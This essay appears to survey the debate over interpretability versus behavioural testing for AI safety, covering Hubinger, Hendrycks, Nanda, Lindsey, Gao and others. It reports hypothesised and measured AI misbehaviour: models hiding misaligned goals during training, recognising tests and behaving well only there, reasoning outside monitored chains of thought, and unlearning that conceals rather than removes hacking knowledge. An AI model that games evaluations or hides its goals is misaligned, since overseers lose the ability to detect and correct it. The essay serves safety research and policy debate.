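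The case for haste depends on whether cheaper tests could replace the scan. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has argued since 2023 that they can't. A model that can deceive its testers can pass any behavioural test it recognises, so passing doesn't show that the model is safe. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), he proposed judging developers on how well they understand their models, though he had no existing method for measuring that understanding.

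In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) accepts that most current models are fairly well aligned. The misaligned ones have been easy to catch because they wrote down their reasoning and misbehaved in staged tests. He gives two main reasons to expect this to change.

Models learn to imitate characters during training. A weak model can play a villain from science fiction but would play a real superintelligence badly, so training gives it little reward for trying. As models improve, playing a superintelligence starts to earn more reward, and a misaligned character of that kind would be much better at hiding. A model might also develop lasting goals of its own if it is trained on enough long tasks, such as running a business, where acquiring money and influence is useful. It would then have a reason to behave well in training to keep those goals from being changed, and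 its good behaviour would leave training with nothing to correct.

In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25% from long tasks and 10% to 15% from misaligned characters. He put the chance that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model at 5% to 10%, and has since lowered it to 1% to 5%. These are one person's estimates, but the revision shows that he changes them in response to evidence.

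He argues for internal methods because a more capable model can get better at pretending to be aligned, but it isn't clear that it gets better at doing so without thinking about the pretence. Overseeing models' thinking therefore need not become harder as they improve, even if overseeing their behaviour does.

This may be too hopeful, because a tool can miss a thought that nobody tried to hide. Most of the tools in the AuditBench and Pando experiments missed planted faults in this way. Retraining a model against an internal alarm can also teach it to evade the alarm. Hubinger himself names nine lines of research that he thinks matter for the hard parts of alignment. Interpretability is only one, and several others, such as building model organisms and predicting how training generalises, are largely behavioural.

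### The argument for outcomes first

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the opposing case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They argue that years of work by talented people have produced few usable results. They expect little improvement, because a large model's behaviour depends on a vast number of small interactions, and any account short enough for a person to follow would omit most of them. They would still work partly with a model's internals, by finding patterns spread across the whole network, such as one that corresponds to honesty, and controlling those without explaining each part.

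If critics have counted the successes of interpretability research fairly, its poor record is a reasonable guide to the near future. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks they have not. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new method of inspecting image classifiers to build one that beat its rivals, and later discoveries inside language models led to better designs. These examples show that the field has produced something of practical value, but they are mostly improvements in capability, so they do little to show that it has made models safer.

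Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put many defences outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The email could be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and what the link or attachment does. The model may have neither piece of information, in which case even a perfect reading of its activations would not show whether the email is fraudulent, but an email filter can check the link.

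This argument is strongest for misuse. It also covers some accidents, since isolating a security test protects outside systems whatever is happening inside the model. It applies less well when a distressed person reads a chatbot's reply, because the words can cause harm directly, with no outside institution to intervene.

### Interpretability as one layer of defence

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a middle position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He doesn't expect any current line of research, whether on models' internals or their behaviour, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying that interpretability is "not the one thing that will save us", but that adding value for earlier systems would be enough to justify the investment. In September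 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision, which Nanda had once shared, was probably dead.

Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose one model in ten is secretly misaligned, and a tool detects 30% of those while raising a false alarm on 2% of the others. Then

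chance of misalignment after an alarm = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 63%

chance of misalignment after no alarm = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 7%

An alarm would justify stopping a release, but the absence of one barely changes the developer's estimate of the risk, because it was only 10% to begin with. The same arithmetic applies to a behavioural test that detects only 30% of misaligned models.

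One layer of checks can also catch what another misses. If behavioural tests miss a share *b* of dangerous models, internal tools miss a share *i*, and the misses are independent, then both miss a share *b* × *i*. Cutting the internal tools' miss rate by ten percentage points therefore cuts the combined rate by 0.1 × *b*. That is a reduction of 2 percentage points for a fault that shows up readily in behaviour, with *b* at 20%, and 9.5 points for one that a model conceals, with *b* at 95%.

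The calculation explains how Nanda and Hubinger can read the same experiments and want different things, since they may have different faults in mind. But it assumes independence, which is generous to internal tools. If those tools catch only the models that a few good questions would also have exposed, they add nothing.

### Two laboratories change direction

On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain the decision partly through work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team calculated

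*v* = activations on a prompt about being tested − activations on a prompt about a real user

and subtracted a multiple of *v* from the model's activations while it took the tests. The misaligned behaviour returned, at a rate of about 8%. That figure isn't necessarily the true rate in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem and might have affected other behaviour too. Still, it exposed a fault that the test scores had concealed.

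In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that the fix needed only a subtraction, and that years of ambitious reverse engineering had contributed essentially nothing to it.

His team had also been disappointed by its own work. In the first half of 2024 it tried to make sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, and he thinks it learned little. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before the tool became useful. Accuracy was a stand-in for understanding, as extra heartbeats had been for the risk of death. When the team began testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, the autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods wherever researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. They were more useful for finding ideas that researchers had not thought of.

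The team now starts from a goal, such as stopping future models from recognising tests, and chooses a task that it can measure today and that should track progress. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and designs new ones only if those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything they can validate. The team accepts that much of this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. It does not claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

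Hendrycks commented under the announcement that the outcome was foreseeable, and recalled leaving interpretability out of an earlier list of open problems in AI safety. A doubt stated before the disappointing results deserves more credit than one raised afterward.

Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but that this has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. The team concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. It does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they are still far from meeting Amodei's target for 2027.

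Both teams criticised programmes they had worked on for years, which makes their accounts more credible than praise would have been. The accounts are not independent, however, because the leading example in DeepMind's argument came from Lindsey's team. Companies also have their own reasons to prefer research that produces useful results before the next release.

### When models stop writing down their reasoning

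Lindsey wants more research on models' internals in the near term, even without a full understanding of mechanisms, partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

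This is a better argument for internal methods than any available when Amodei wrote, because it rests on measurements of released models. It mainly shows that one behavioural method is getting weaker. Researchers would still have to show that reading activations can replace it, and a model that needs fewer words to solve a problem isn't necessarily concealing anything.

Monitors can also watch what a model does, and in the 2026 break-ins one monitor worked better on Mythos 5 without the model's written reasoning. Lindsey argues that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Interpretability is a natural way to study this, but in the break-ins investigators learned more from reruns than from activations.

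### The case for keeping the ambitious programme

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argues against giving up on fully understanding models. Gao compares this understanding to using a debugger. Programmers can look for a fault by making a program print messages as it runs, but each message gives only a small clue. A debugger lets them stop the program and look inside, where they often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may or may not be scheming.

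Gao also argues that understanding a method stays useful for longer than knowing only that it works, because future systems will probably differ a great deal from present ones. A developer who knows why an alignment method works has some idea which changes would break it, but one who found it by trial and error may get no warning. The navy had this problem when it switched from lemons to limes without knowing why lemons prevented scurvy, although comparing crews would also have revealed the mistake.

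Gao thinks progress towards full understanding can also be measured. One test is to keep only the parts of a network that supposedly explain a behaviour, replace everything else with its average activity, and see whether the behaviour persists. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit used more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours the new method, because the team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have thought of.

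One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because a person can't grasp all the detail in a model and anything left out might invalidate the explanation. The same reader still wanted such research to continue, for the new capabilities it might provide. Another worried that simpler methods are limited, because selecting against a signal of misbehaviour favours models whose misbehaviour doesn't produce that signal.

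In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (autumn 2026), Nick Cammarata presents new evidence on how hard neural networks are to understand, disputing the common belief that they pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined (counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately) had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. If the 90% figure holds up, researchers can study neurons directly instead of training a second model to untangle them.

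Cammarata, of Goodfire, calls the claim a working hypothesis. Potts regards it as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The two percentages are compatible, since someone could name every part of an engine without knowing how it runs. Goodfire gives more detailed support in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), including written descriptions that help predict when a neuron will fire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters asks whether this support would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has never encountered, where an explanation would be most valuable.

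In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for practical safety tasks. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who only asked the model questions might have believed the knowledge was gone, though brief retraining could probably also have exposed it.

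*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to practical tasks of this sort. It argues that interpretability requires more resources than behavioural methods but must outperform them on their own metrics, so work survives for scoring well rather than for explaining something. Researchers should, in its words, "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". A commenter on DeepMind's announcement made the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

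Chasing short-term usefulness is risky, but so is having no outside check on research. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They report that popular interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this without requiring short-term usefulness by testing explanations on random networks and using them to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed.

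### What a claim about priorities has to establish

Saying that interpretability deserves priority can mean that the field is valuable, or that the next researcher or the next million dollars should go to it. Only the second meaning helps a funder decide what to fund. *Reverse engineering*, a page in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on that part of interpretability. If a field's value grew with the square root of its staff, the next person would add half as much as the average person already there.

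DeepMind's recommendation is about the next researcher, while Gao mainly worries that the whole field might leave, so their positions are closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Gao more deeply because they doubt that further effort will produce an understanding of the mechanisms at all. If Cammarata's result proved correct, it would make each additional researcher more productive. It may also attract private money, reducing the need for other funding. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

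Henry argues that people should try to interpret AI systems whatever the odds of catastrophe, because doing so is one way to learn those odds. But he agrees that the odds should determine how much to spend on the work, which is most of what a funder wants to know.

Lead time matters as well. Suppose the danger that a programme is meant to prevent has the same chance *q* of arriving each year. A programme that takes *L* years finishes in time with probability

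(1 − *q*)ᴸ

If *q* is 20%, work that takes 18 months has a 72% chance of being ready, and work that takes ten years has an 11% chance. The longer programme would be the better choice only if it were nearly seven times as valuable when finished. If *q* is 5%, it would need to be only about one and a half times as valuable. Amodei's short forecast therefore makes the problem urgent but also weakens the case for slow ways of solving it.

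AI may shorten the work. Cammarata expects AI agents to run experiments on neurons at great scale, and one of Gao's supporters hopes that they will do much of the research. Hubinger also wants to automate alignment research, but argues against leaving the hard problems until then, because people will need to judge the automated work, which is difficult if they have never attempted such work themselves, and because competition between companies may leave little time at the end. The agent that tried to invent a better internal method for Pando made little progress, though today's agents are more capable.

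The parties also disagree about whether internal and behavioural work replace or support each other. The two compete for researchers, and in the calculation with two layers, better behavioural tests make internal tools less valuable. But Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that interpretability depends on studying behaviour. A researcher has to know what a model does before explaining how it does it, and usually checks the explanation by changing something inside the model and watching what it does next. Internal methods can also help behavioural research, as when Lindsey's team used a simple change to activations to repair a behavioural test. A funder who cut behavioural research to pay for interpretability could therefore weaken both.

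Much of the remaining disagreement is about which harms matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind misuse that institutions can intercept, while Hubinger worries most about a model that learns to protect its own goals during long tasks. He concedes that he would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away faults they could easily detect. He thinks researchers can probably start studying the harder case now by training model organisms on long tasks and checking whether tools that examine a model's internals detect anything that behavioural tests miss.
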